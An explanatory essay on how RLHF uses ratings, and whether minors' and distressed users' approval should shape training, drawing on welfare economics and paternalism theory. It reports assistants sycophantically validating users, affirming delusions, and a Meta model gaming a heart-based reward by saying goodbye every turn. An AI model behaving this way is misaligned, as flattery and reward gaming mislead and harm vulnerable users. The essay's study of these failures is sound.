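# When Should the Preferences of Minors and Distressed Users Count in Training AI Models?

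## How users' ratings shape a model, and why vulnerable users pose a problem

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A developer first trains the program on a vast body of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge but hardly any tendency to be useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model at this early stage that had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about Florida politics and a deadline under an internet gambling law.

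To make the model useful, developers first show it many questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer them. Then they collect people's opinions of its answers and adjust it to produce more of what people favoured and less of what they did not. Any information that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely in this way is a training signal. When that information is human opinion, the procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

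Training a model on users' ratings relies on the assumption that people approve of what is good for them. This assumption is fairly harmless when an adult is choosing between two explanations of compound interest. It is weakest for a 13-year-old or someone in the middle of a crisis. But a developer who ignored their ratings would be shaping the product without input from the people it may affect most.

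### From a choice to a score

The standard raw material is a paired comparison. Someone sees two answers to the same message and picks the better one. ChatGPT sometimes puts such a pair in front of its users, and developers also pay people to judge pairs all day. To turn the picks into numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

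Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers A. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. When the gap is zero, a judge is equally likely to pick either answer, and when r(A) is much higher than r(B), nearly every judge picks A.

In an invented case, a user writes late at night that their friends went out without them and must all hate them. Answer A agrees and advises dropping the friends. Answer B sympathises, offers some other explanations and suggests asking one of the friends about it. A hundred people who have sent similar messages compare the two answers, and 75 choose A. The gap between the answers' scores that fits this 75% preference is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.10.

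To produce these scores, developers train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. For every recorded choice, training imposes a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small if the chosen answer already scores well above the other and large if it scores below. In the example, the average penalty per vote is 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.56 with a gap of 1.10. A gap of 2 raises it to 0.63, because a gap that wide implies that fewer than 25 people would disagree. The scores therefore settle about 1.10 apart. The finished reward model can then score answers that no one has rated, including answers to messages from people who have never rated anything.

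Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it plainly: the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates these by a set of reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. The relative weight of the signals shapes the result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the standard formula for where this process ends up in the ideal case:

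new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(β × score)

The number β measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often. With β at 1, the share of A rises to 75%, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 2 it rises to 90%, and with β at 3 to 96%, so users would almost always get an answer that a quarter of raters rejected. The effect also depends on how often the starting model gave each answer. If it gave A only once in a hundred times, setting β to 2 would raise that to about eight in a hundred.

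### Thumbs, hearts and paid raters

Most people who use an assistant never see two answers side by side, but they can press a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a similar button. User feedback means ratings or choices of this kind from people using a product, as opposed to the judgements of paid raters. A developer can train a model directly on these single ratings. Lambert's *Lecture 8* mentions one method for this, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't need pairs of answers. A developer can also train a reward model to predict which button a user will press.

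Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the second approach at Meta, where chatbot users can attach a heart to a message. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionable chat. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it began saying goodbye, sometimes on every turn, because users often leave a heart as a conversation ends.

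Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, and the hearts cluster in conversations such as those the researchers call "AI bonding". A small, emotionally involved share of conversations was therefore shaping the model for everyone. These figures don't identify vulnerable users, but the clustering suggests that their share of the signal is not negligible.

Using paid raters instead of users avoids ratings given in distress, because paid raters work under written guidelines and have no personal stake in the answer. But it also leaves out users' own judgments. Han and colleagues object that annotators may not share the priorities of ordinary users, and Lambert asks whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

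### Sycophancy

The best-known effect of training on approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Being warm, or agreeing with someone who is right, does not count. Answer A in the example is sycophantic if the friends do not hate the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation makes a model more sycophantic when agreement with false beliefs is correlated with high reward among the starting model's answers. They trace this correlation to raters who tend to favour agreement.

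Raters favor validating answers less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the responses in three collections of human comparisons for how far they validated the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons won by the less validating answer from the share won by the more validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers playing the part of users, 8.6 among real users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of this preference for validation appeared where agreement was warranted.

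The exceptions matter more here than the averages. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. On Chatbot Arena, the margin also roughly doubled from low-stakes to high-stakes conversations. The collections differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the difference between real and recruited users may not be the only cause of the contrast. Still, a message like "my friends must all hate me" is the kind of claim on which users' votes and annotators' votes differed.

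### What approval is supposed to prove

A developer who treats a user's click as evidence of what is good for that user infers first that the click reflects a preference, and then that satisfying the preference improves the user's welfare. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that choices show what is better for the chooser.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes the first inference, that ratings reflect real preferences. Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. Even when people have real preferences, their choices can misrepresent them. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that the person wants them,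 when the person would rather eat better and is giving in to habit. The chapter also describes doctors whose prescribing changes as they tire during the day. These doctors are competent, so even competent adults' approval can be unreliable evidence. Such failures are more likely with vulnerable users, and they take three main forms.

The rater may be misinformed. A confident false answer about medication looks the same as a confident true one, and a child is less able to check it. Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and the researchers' reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses.

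Users' ratings may be short-sighted. A thumbs up records how an answer feels when it arrives, but regret comes later, if at all, when the user is no longer asked for a rating. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues make this their main criticism of current training in *Position* (2026), which argues for assistants that serve long-term well-being. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in one ChatGPT update.

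The assistant may also have influenced the user who is rating it. Anderson and colleagues collect press accounts of users who became delusional over days of conversation while the assistant kept affirming their reading of events. Relatives who read the conversations described how users came to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for their beliefs. A thumbs up near the end of such a conversation partly reflects the influence of the earlier messages. These accounts establish that this happens but provide little evidence of how often. The danger for training is still clear, because a model can earn approval by changing the judgment of the person rating it.

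Collecting more ratings does not fix these problems, because only random errors cancel out in a large sample. Errors that consistently favour the comforting answer remain, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the biased result.

### Who is vulnerable, and which question is at issue

Here, a vulnerable user is one whose age or current state makes it more likely that what they approve of differs from what is good for them. The term describes the user's situation and is not a permanent label. A 13-year-old's thumbs up on an explanation of fractions may be excellent evidence that it works for 13-year-olds, and better evidence than a mathematician's.

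Age and distress raise different practical problems. A user remains a minor for years, so a developer who knows the user's age can set a rule in advance. A crisis may start suddenly and pass within days, and account details don't show it, so the developer has to infer it from the conversation and will sometimes be wrong. However, a person in crisis can often look back within days and say whether the answer helped, while a child may need years to judge that. Some users are both minors and in distress.

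Discussions of such users tend to conflate three questions: how the model should answer this person now, whether the company may collect and keep this person's conversations, and whether this person's approval should change the model for everyone. A model can respond to a frightened teenager with great care while the company discards the teenager's rating. A company can have valid consent to store a conversation, and good reason to study it for safety failures, without treating the thumbs up at the end as a sign that the answer was good. Privacy law mostly concerns collection, and crisis protocols cover the reply.

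The question here is the third one, whether users' approval should count in training. It is unusual in that it mostly concerns people other than the rater. Discounting a rating means giving it less weight in training than other ratings get. This takes nothing away from the user in that conversation, but it reduces their influence over the answers that they and other people will receive later.

### Four things to do with a rating

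A developer can count the rating fully, reduce its weight, exclude it, or replace it with the judgement of a proxy, meaning a person, panel or written standard that stands in for the user. We assume here that 60 of the hundred people who voted on the message about the friends were in acute distress when they voted, and that 57 of those 60 chose answer A. Of the other 40, 18 chose A and 22 chose the other answer. The last column of the table is calculated, as before, for a model that starts out giving each answer half the time, with β at 2. For the proxy row, we assume that a panel reviews the 60 cases and picks A in 15.

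| Treatment of the 60 ratings | Votes for A | Votes for B | Score gap | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fully | 75 | 25 | +1.10 | 90% |
| Halve their weight | 46.5 | 23.5 | +0.68 | 80% |
| Exclude | 18 | 22 | −0.20 | 40% |
| Replace with the panel's choice | 33 | 67 | −0.71 | 20% |

Halving the weight of distressed users' votes achieves little, because most people who send this kind of message are in distress. For the two answers to tie, the developer would have to cut each of those votes to about 7% of its normal weight, which is effectively exclusion.

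Giving every rating full weight is also a decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels follows an implicit rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not anyone chose it. When the labels come from user feedback, that rule gives the most influence to the users who rate most often.

Excluding a user's ratings requires a justification, and the economists Bernheim and Rangel offer one in their account of when an analyst may disregard a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a more mechanical test: exclude or downweight raters who contradict themselves when they rate the same item again. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But consistency is the wrong test for this problem, because someone in despair may consistently prefer answers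 that confirm the despair.

Developers also can't solve the problem just by discarding examples that look like flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization (2026)* reports that models learned sycophancy from comparisons with no blatant examples of it, in which the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user almost equally.

A proxy keeps the distressed users' conversations in the training data, but a panel rates the responses in their place. This produces the largest change in the table, and the entire difference between 40% and 20% comes from the panel's opinion of what 60 other people needed to hear.

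## What behavioural welfare economics says about distrusting a choice

A developer who leaves distressed users' ratings out of training needs a better reason than disagreeing with them. Economists have a similar problem. For well over half a century they judged whether a policy made someone better off by asking what that person would choose. But that question can have two answers. In an example from *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018), someone ordering next week's lunch may pick a salad just after a meal and a sandwich when hungry.

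Some economists responded to inconsistent choices by trying to reconstruct the "true preferences" behind them, and others by asking people how happy they were. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) kept choice as the standard but dropped the requirement that choices agree with one another. Under this approach, an analyst first decides which choices deserve respect, then draws only conclusions that none of those choices contradicts. This suits ratings because it separates the factual question of whether someone understood what they were choosing from whether the analyst likes the choice.

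Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, offers three possible reasons to defer to people's choices. Choices may be good evidence of well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or choosing for oneself may matter in its own right. Only the first reason clearly weakens when a person chooses badly. The second also applies to companies, because a company that may overrule its users whenever it thinks they are unwise could misuse that power, even if it usually judges their ratings correctly.

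### A choice and its setting

Bernheim and Rangel describe a decision as a pair (X, d), which they call a generalized choice situation. X is the set of options open to the person, given the information they have. The ancillary condition, d, is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as part of what the person gets. Typical examples are the time of choosing, the order of a list, a default option, or an arbitrary number seen beforehand. C(X, d) is whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation.

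Suppose the user who sent the late-night message about the friends picks the validating reply A that night and the candid reply B the next day. The two choices may not contradict each other, because they may concern different things.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating X from d by imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a planner has to give a person either a red car or a green one, the colour stays the same whoever chooses, so it belongs to the option. The moment at which the person makes up their mind does not carry over to the planner's decision, so it belongs to d. By this test, the user's distress belongs to both the option and d. The user will read the reply in distress no matter who selected it, so that distress is part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger and moods in this way, as states that change what an option is worth. But the user is also in distress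 while choosing, and this belongs to d because it would not carry over if someone else chose.

So if the user says the next day that they would like candid replies now that they feel better, the two choices don't conflict. They want comfort when distressed and candour when calm, and an assistant could provide both. The choices conflict only if the next-day choice is also about replies on a night of crisis. Since nobody can choose what has already happened, it must be about which reply the user wants if another such night comes. From here on, A and B are replies that the user would read on such a night, d₁ means choosing during the crisis, and d₂ means choosing the day after.

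### Ranking options without settling the conflict

Bernheim and Rangel replace the ordinary notion of preference with a relation they write as P*. Let G be the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choice situations from which the analyst takes guidance. Then

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

A person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when they could have x, and x is then better for them. In the example, C({A, B}, d₁) = {A} and C({A, B}, d₂) = {B}. If both situations are in G, P* does not rank the replies, because the user chooses A in one situation and B in the other.

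P* can still be useful when it leaves two options unranked. For example, a third reply, Z, might tell the user to stop being dramatic. If the user never picks Z when A or B is on offer, in either state, then A P* Z and B P* Z, and the developer has good grounds for training against Z. In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, a woman wants salad when she plans her lunch and pizza when lunchtime comes. P* does not rank the two dishes, but it can rank salad plus 50 cents above pizza, and pizza plus 75 cents above salad. A developer could similarly try improving one of the replies before deciding which of the user's choices to distrust. If a version of B with a warmer opening beats A both on the night and the day after, then it beats A under P*, and the developer does not have to overrule either choice.

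P* never contains a cycle, however erratic a person's choices are. If it ranked a above b, b above c and c above a, a person offered all three could choose none of them, because each would be ruled out by another available option. This contradicts the requirement that the person choose something.

This argument depends on a choice from all three options, and training data often contain only pairs. Bernheim and Rangel give an example in which someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a from the full set. From the pairs alone, P* is circular. Adding the choice from the full set leaves a and c unranked, which removes the circle. If a reward model were trained on equal numbers of those three paired votes, the best-fitting scores for the three options would be equal, which would hide the circle.

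In a 2016 restatement of the theory, Bernheim argued that any sensible ranking should meet three requirements. First, it should contain no cycles. Second, it should put x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Third, if the person chooses y from some set in the domain, it should put nothing else in that set above y. Only P* meets all three. The second requirement forces the ranking to include everything in P*. If the ranking also put some x above some y where P* does not, then the person chose y somewhere in the domain when x was available, so the ranking would violate the third requirement.

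P* therefore never contradicts a choice that the analyst has kept in the domain G, so deciding whom to overrule means deciding which choices belong in G.

### What pruning does

Removing a choice situation from G is called pruning. The table shows the result for the user's two choices.

| Situations left in the domain | Ranking under P* |
|---|---|
| Both | None |
| Only the choice made the day after (d₂) | B above A |
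| Only the choice made in the crisis (d₁) | A above B |
| Neither | None that means anything |

The usual reason for dropping d₁ is that the user was in no state to think. But someone could equally drop d₂ on the ground that the user, now rested, has forgotten how badly they needed comfort, and the pattern of choices cannot settle which to drop. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same dispute over self-control. Some people trust the choice made in advance, because temptation has not yet set in. Others trust the choice made in the moment, because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them and over-intellectualise it beforehand.

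Pruning can only sharpen P*. P* ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y in any situation in G where both are available. Removing a situation removes a possible counterexample, so existing rankings still hold and new ones may appear. The sharper ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because discarding sound choices can also add rankings.

The analyst also cannot discard every choice situation. If no remaining situation offered both A and B, the condition for P* would hold trivially in both directions, and each reply would rank above the other. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by requiring that every finite set of options appear in G in at least one setting.

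When Bernheim and Rangel prune one of a person's choices, they rely on that person's other choices instead. Excluding ratings from training is not quite the same. If a developer deletes 60 distressed users' votes from a pool of 100, the remaining 40 votes come from other people, who may or may not resemble the 60. To prune in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, the developer would need to know what the 60 choose at other times.

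### Misunderstanding is a ground for pruning, distress is not

Of the grounds for distrusting a choice, Bernheim and Rangel defend faulty information processing most fully. A person perceives a different set of options from the one they face, because they overlook an option, forget a fact, misjudge the consequences or have been slow to learn from experience. Suppose someone chooses x when they hear both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read easily, the choice of x is the better guide. We can tell this from the lighting, without judging the merits of x.

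The two economists had already applied this reasoning to addiction in 2004. They cited research showing that the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and that addictive drugs make it exaggerate the reward when drug-related cues are present. They concluded that choices made near such cues rest on bad forecasts, and that an analyst should look to choices made away from them, such as advance commitments. Their argument depends on this specific malfunction and, as Bernheim and Taubinsky point out, does not show that wanting something now is generally a bias.

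The 2016 restatement expresses the principle using two kinds of judgement. A direct judgement concerns an outcome that someone cares about for its own sake, and an indirect judgement concerns a means to such an outcome. Bernheim imagines a woman choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She chooses the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas, her favourite. She is wrong about what the box contains, but there is nothing wrong with her taste in fruit. One of Bernheim's two premises is therefore that each person is the best judge of their own well-being in direct judgements, and in indirect judgements when correctly informed.

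On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstands the options or their consequences, in a way that conflicts with information they have, and would choose differently in a setting without that misunderstanding. Misunderstanding alone is not enough, because the woman might prefer pears to apples anyway. Choosing differently in another setting is not enough either, because people can weigh the same things differently on different days. Researchers have found that some decisions vary with the weather, and Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective reason to say that rain distorts judgement and sunshine does not.

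Distress, like rain, is not a reason to prune a choice unless someone shows that it caused a misunderstanding. A distressed user may think reply A reflects real knowledge about the friends. They may be too agitated to read past the first line of reply B. They may expect dropping the friends to bring lasting relief when it will not. Each of these misunderstandings would justify pruning the choice if the user picks B once it is cleared up. But a user may know that A is only comforting talk, understand what B offers, and still want the comfort. An analyst who overrides that choice is disagreeing with the user about what matters when they are distressed.

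Regret the next day is not enough to show that a choice was a mistake. A user who says "I wish I had picked the other one" may be expressing a new mood, while one who says "I thought it knew something about my friends" has identified an error. Bernheim makes this distinction with the boxes of fruit and also suggests gathering evidence from tests of whether people grasp a relevant concept, studies of attention and memory, and factual questions about the options. A developer could ask a sample of users, right after they rate a reply, what it advised and whether the assistant had any evidence for what it said.

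Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi applied this method in an experiment. They offered people an investment of $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and a simple promise of $24 in 15 days, which is worth the same. Someone who values the two differently is reacting to the description. If that person also fails a test on compound interest, the researchers discard the person's valuation of the investment and keep the one for the promise.

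The study then used these pairs to evaluate a course in financial education. The course improved participants' knowledge and moved their valuations in the expected direction, but it did not make their decisions better overall. Participants had responded to its motivational rhetoric rather than its substance. So users who pick more candid replies after a warning about flattery may not understand the replies any better than before.

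When hard evidence is missing, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to treat a situation as provisionally suspect if reasonable people would agree that it makes clear thinking difficult. The analyst then checks whether the conclusions change when choices made in that situation are included. A developer would train one model with the crisis ratings and one without, then compare how they answer distressed users. If the answers are the same, the dispute about pruning has no practical importance.

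### Weaker grounds, and the problem with asking the user

Bernheim and Rangel also consider pruning by coherence, which means keeping the choices that fit together and discarding the anomalies. But any choice is coherent if the analyst looks at a small enough group. The user's choices on bad nights may agree with one another, as may their choices on ordinary days, so coherence does not show which group to discard.

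Simplicity is another possible criterion, since people may think more clearly about simple decisions. It would favour single choices between two options, but the user faces that kind of choice on both occasions, so it gives no reason to trust one over the other. Restricting the data to pairs would also risk the circles described above.

A third idea is preponderance, which means following what the person usually chooses. The result depends on what the analyst counts. A user who opens the app mainly when distressed leaves many crisis ratings and few calm ones, so counting ratings favours A, while counting the days of that user's life might favour B. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may choose best in a rare situation, for instance if they understand the options only when someone presents them in an unusual way.

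Bernheim and Rangel doubt that it helps much to ask the user which of their two choices we should follow. They call this a meta-choice, a choice between choices. The user has to answer at a particular time and in a particular mood, so the answer is one more choice with its own ancillary condition. An answer given in advance and at leisure resembles the next-day choice, so it can hardly be a neutral test of that choice. Asking the user which of their answers to trust raises the same problem again, and so on without end.

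A meta-choice can also add errors. In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, a woman can take a 100-question test in history or biology and earn a dollar for each right answer. She would get 80 right in history and 85 in biology, so switching from history to biology is worth $5 to her. But she believes she would get 70 and 95, so she would pay up to $25 to switch. Similarly, a user who sets a preference for candid replies in crises may misjudge how they will react to a candid reply. The setting is still evidence, and it is better evidence if the user has been through a crisis before and remembers it accurately.

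None of these tests justifies giving a rating half its normal weight. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a choice is either in the domain or out of it. A partial weight would need something like a probability that the choice is a mistake, and Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective method for estimating one. Rarity doesn't reliably identify mistakes either, because unusual choices are the better guide where confusing situations are more common than clear ones. That could easily be the case for a message that people mostly send in distress.

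### Is a thumbs up a choice?

All of this concerns choices, and a thumbs up may not be one. Bernheim's other premise in 2016 is that when people choose, they try to select what they judge best for themselves. This is also why he ranks choices above self-reported well-being, which is people's answers when asked how happy or satisfied they are. He doubts that the mind stores a true preference for choices to reveal, and thinks people put together an overall judgement only when they need one.

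The argument is that people's choices guide a policy maker better than their survey answers do. A policy maker has to select something for a person's benefit, and people choosing for themselves weigh up their experience for the same purpose. A person answering a survey is instead making what Bernheim calls "a choice of words". For example, a woman at a party may say that wine would make her happier, then take a soda because she is driving home. If a host had to pick her drink, her choice would be a better guide than her statement.

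By this standard a thumbs up is a report, because the user has already received the reply and pressing the button doesn't change it. The user could mean "this was accurate", "thank you" or "I feel better", much as Meta's users often left a heart when saying goodbye. Picking between two replies is closer to a choice, particularly if the conversation continues from the one picked. Asking for a rewrite, changing a setting or leaving the conversation is fully a choice, because it changes what the user gets.

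A developer who discounts a thumbs up is therefore not overruling a choice in Bernheim's sense, so the presumption in favour of choices doesn't directly protect that rating. Ratings that users give later are also reports, so they have no higher standing. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but many gave ratings that low for times in the past. People seem more willing to admit past unhappiness than present unhappiness, which may explain part of the drop when a user rates a conversation lower the next day.

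Bernheim would still use self-reports, but as evidence of what people would choose if they understood the options. Because the reports are used only for prediction, nobody has to decide whether to ask about "happiness" or "satisfaction". In experiments, combining several imperfect answers statistically gave much smaller errors than taking one answer at face value. In training, a thumbs up, a next-day rating and the user's later behaviour could all help to predict an informed choice. The developer would need some real, well-informed choices to fit the predictions to, and ordinary product data contain few of them.

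### Young children, dementia and anxiety attacks

Sometimes nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, and discarding those choices leaves too few to assess the person's welfare. Bernheim and Rangel give Alzheimer's disease, other dementias and severe injuries to the brain's information-processing circuits as possible examples. They add that "we might regard decisions by young children as inherently suspect."

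They offer no evidence for that remark about children, and it fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument, which requires evidence about particular situations. The remark is plausible for a four-year-old, but it does not justify discarding all of a 13-year-old's ratings. A developer who followed the main argument would ask which kinds of reply 13-year-olds misunderstand and keep their ratings of the others.

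For the missing choices, Bernheim and Rangel propose using proxies, people whose decision-making is not suspect but who otherwise resemble the person. They might make similar choices in situations that are not suspect, or find similar outcomes pleasant or unpleasant. A good proxy for a 13-year-old might be a 16-year-old who enjoys and dreads the same things. A parent or a child psychologist may understand the options better but be a worse match.

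Anxiety attacks have to be handled differently because they change what a person feels as well as impairing their thinking. Bernheim and Rangel say the analyst should work out how a clear-thinking person's choices depend on their feelings, then predict what that person would choose if they felt what the sufferer feels. They say it would be wrong to replace the sufferer's choices with those of someone who feels normal.

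To illustrate the difference this makes with invented numbers, suppose a clear-thinking person values a reply by adding the relief it brings now to its later effect on their life. Reply A's later effect is −3 and reply B's is +1.

| Who reads the reply | Relief from A | Relief from B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calm person | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| A person in an anxiety attack | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

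A calm proxy who consults their own feelings picks B, but a proxy matched on hedonic response picks A, because the relief is worth more to someone in that state. If the later harm from A were −5 instead of −3, the matched proxy would also pick B. The answer depends on how much harm the validating reply does, which researchers can try to measure.

In the earlier example, a panel reviewed 60 distressed users' cases and chose A in only 15. If its members asked which reply reads better to them, they made the substitution that Bernheim and Rangel reject. The panel should ask what someone in this much pain would choose if they were thinking clearly. Expertise does not solve this problem. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that experts may have different tastes from the people they stand in for, as well as blind spots of their own. They suggest, for example, that medical training might make doctors prone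 to hypochondria.

### Can P* miss a mistake?

Robert Sugden rejects choice as a foundation for judging welfare, but other critics have more technical objections, one of which concerns how much P* leaves out. The economists Manzini and Mariotti studied people who first strike out every option that another option plainly beats, then compare the rest. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the example of someone choosing a hotel who first drops any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another.

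With three options, this procedure can produce the circular pairs described earlier. The person picks c over a when only those two are available, but picks a from all three because b eliminates c. P* leaves a and c unranked, although an analyst who knew the procedure could explain the reversal. Bernheim replies to such critics that the same choices usually fit many procedures, and that people who agree on a model can still disagree about which part of it is the person's preference. Evidence about the procedure can still help analysts decide what belongs in the domain, for instance by showing that people rule out long replies without reading them.

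A more serious objection is that people can be consistently wrong. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who knows what they want but always acts to get as little of it as possible, perhaps because of a mental problem or a bad rule of thumb. This person's choices are consistent, but it would be absurd to infer their welfare from those choices.

Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, give a more realistic case. Drinking alcohol adds 1 to a person's welfare, and being drunk subtracts 2. The person decides whether to drink as though their state would stay the same either way. They therefore compare 1 from drinking with 0 from abstaining when sober, and −1 with −2 when drunk. Drinking scores higher in both states, so they always drink and end up at −1, when abstaining would have left them at 0. Because they never abstain, P* ranks drinking above abstaining. The same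 could happen to a user if validation always feels better than candour on any given night, but weeks of validation make the nights worse. That user might choose A both in the crisis and the day after.

Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that if a person who defeats their own aims really has those aims, there must be some conceivable setting in which they would act on them. For the drinker, this could be a setting in which they see where drinking leads and abstain. If no such setting exists, the analyst may have invented the preference. Dalton and Ghosal also rely on a second setting when they try to detect mistakes from choices alone. Someone who picks a non-smoking restaurant over a smoking one, but smokes wherever it is allowed, is acting against their own interests in one of the two decisions, though an observer cannot tell which from the choices.

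The reply is sound as a rule against inventing preferences for other people, but it depends on someone looking for the other setting. A child may not yet have faced the decision with a good understanding of it, and a person who has been depressed for years may have no recent choices from a better time. A developer who collects ratings only inside the conversation will not see either group choose differently. The validating reply will then remain the preferred one by default, even if one well-timed question would have revealed the reversal.

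## Autonomy objections and the case for paternalism

Suppose a developer asks that well-timed question and finds that a user would choose differently with a clearer view of the replies. The developer then has evidence that the user made a mistake, but it still has to justify correcting that mistake when the user has not asked it to.

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Philosophers have argued about it for more than 150 years, mostly about laws, doctors and parents. Their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to users' ratings of AI responses, because a developer who ignores a rating does not stop the user from doing anything.

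### From Mill to Conly

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. In his view, a person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but never to compel them. Mill counted both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion as compulsion. He defended the principle as serving people's permanent interests and did not appeal to a natural right.

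Mill did not extend his principle of liberty to children, who in his view need protection from their own actions as well as from other people. Later in *On Liberty*, he makes a similar exception for people in acute distress, using the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

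Mill also exempted whole peoples from his principle of liberty. He likened what he called backward societies to children, and accepted despotism over "barbarians" if it improved them. Anyone who relies on his exemption for children should notice how readily he extended it to adults he judged immature. His threshold for societies was that people can improve through "conviction or persuasion", and most 13-year-olds would meet it.

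The American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the exemption for impaired choices in *Harm to Self* (1986). A soft paternalist interferes with a dangerous choice only when it is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will also override the free choice of a competent, informed adult. Feinberg defended the soft version. He thought that ignorance, immaturity and strong moods make a choice less voluntary, and he required more voluntariness as the possible harm became graver and harder to reverse.

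Feinberg gives a developer more grounds for discounting a distressed user's rating than Bernheim and Rangel do. They count distress against a choice only if it causes a misunderstanding. On Feinberg's view, a user who understands both replies but chooses in a panic may still fall short of a voluntary choice when the stakes are high. But he requires less voluntariness when less is at risk, and a rater risks very little by pressing a thumbs up, so his standard would usually accept the rating. The stakes rise only when the developer uses thousands of such ratings to decide how a model answers people in crisis.

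Gerald Dworkin asked in his 1972 essay "Paternalism" what could make interference acceptable to the person subjected to it. Parents who overrule a child are betting that the child will later see the point, which Dworkin called future-oriented consent. Adults might also agree in advance to limited restrictions that protect them from their own lapses. A developer could test both ideas by asking 18-year-olds about replies they rated at 14, and by asking people who have come through a crisis how they want it to treat their ratings from that time. Unless it asks, it could keep claiming that users will approve later without checking whether they do.

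Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, looked for paternalism without compulsion. In their best-known example, a cafeteria director knows that customers take more of whatever food she displays prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she may as well put the healthy food there, and anyone who wants cake can still take it. Thaler and Sunstein call such an arrangement a nudge, and they say that nudges should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) responds to the objection that nudging threatens people's agency. He argues that people keep their agency in full because they remain free to choose.

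The philosopher Sarah Conly considers this too timid. In *Against Autonomy* (2013) she defends outright bans, such as one on cigarettes, because people reliably choose bad means to their own ends. She requires that a ban serve people's own long-term goals, work, do more good than harm, and be the most efficient way to get the result. Conly is a hard paternalist because she would overrule informed adults, but she takes their long-term goals as given. A developer who followed her could discount a competent user's approval of a flattering reply if the user cared more about keeping their friends than about an evening's comfort. The developer would first have to show that discounting such approval leads to better replies.

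### Which judgement is the person's own?

Thaler and Sunstein's phrase "as judged by themselves" does not specify which of a person's judgements should count. Sugden accuses them of switching between two readings of the phrase in their book *Nudge* and argues that either reading, used consistently, would have made the book less persuasive. They come closest to a definition when they describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

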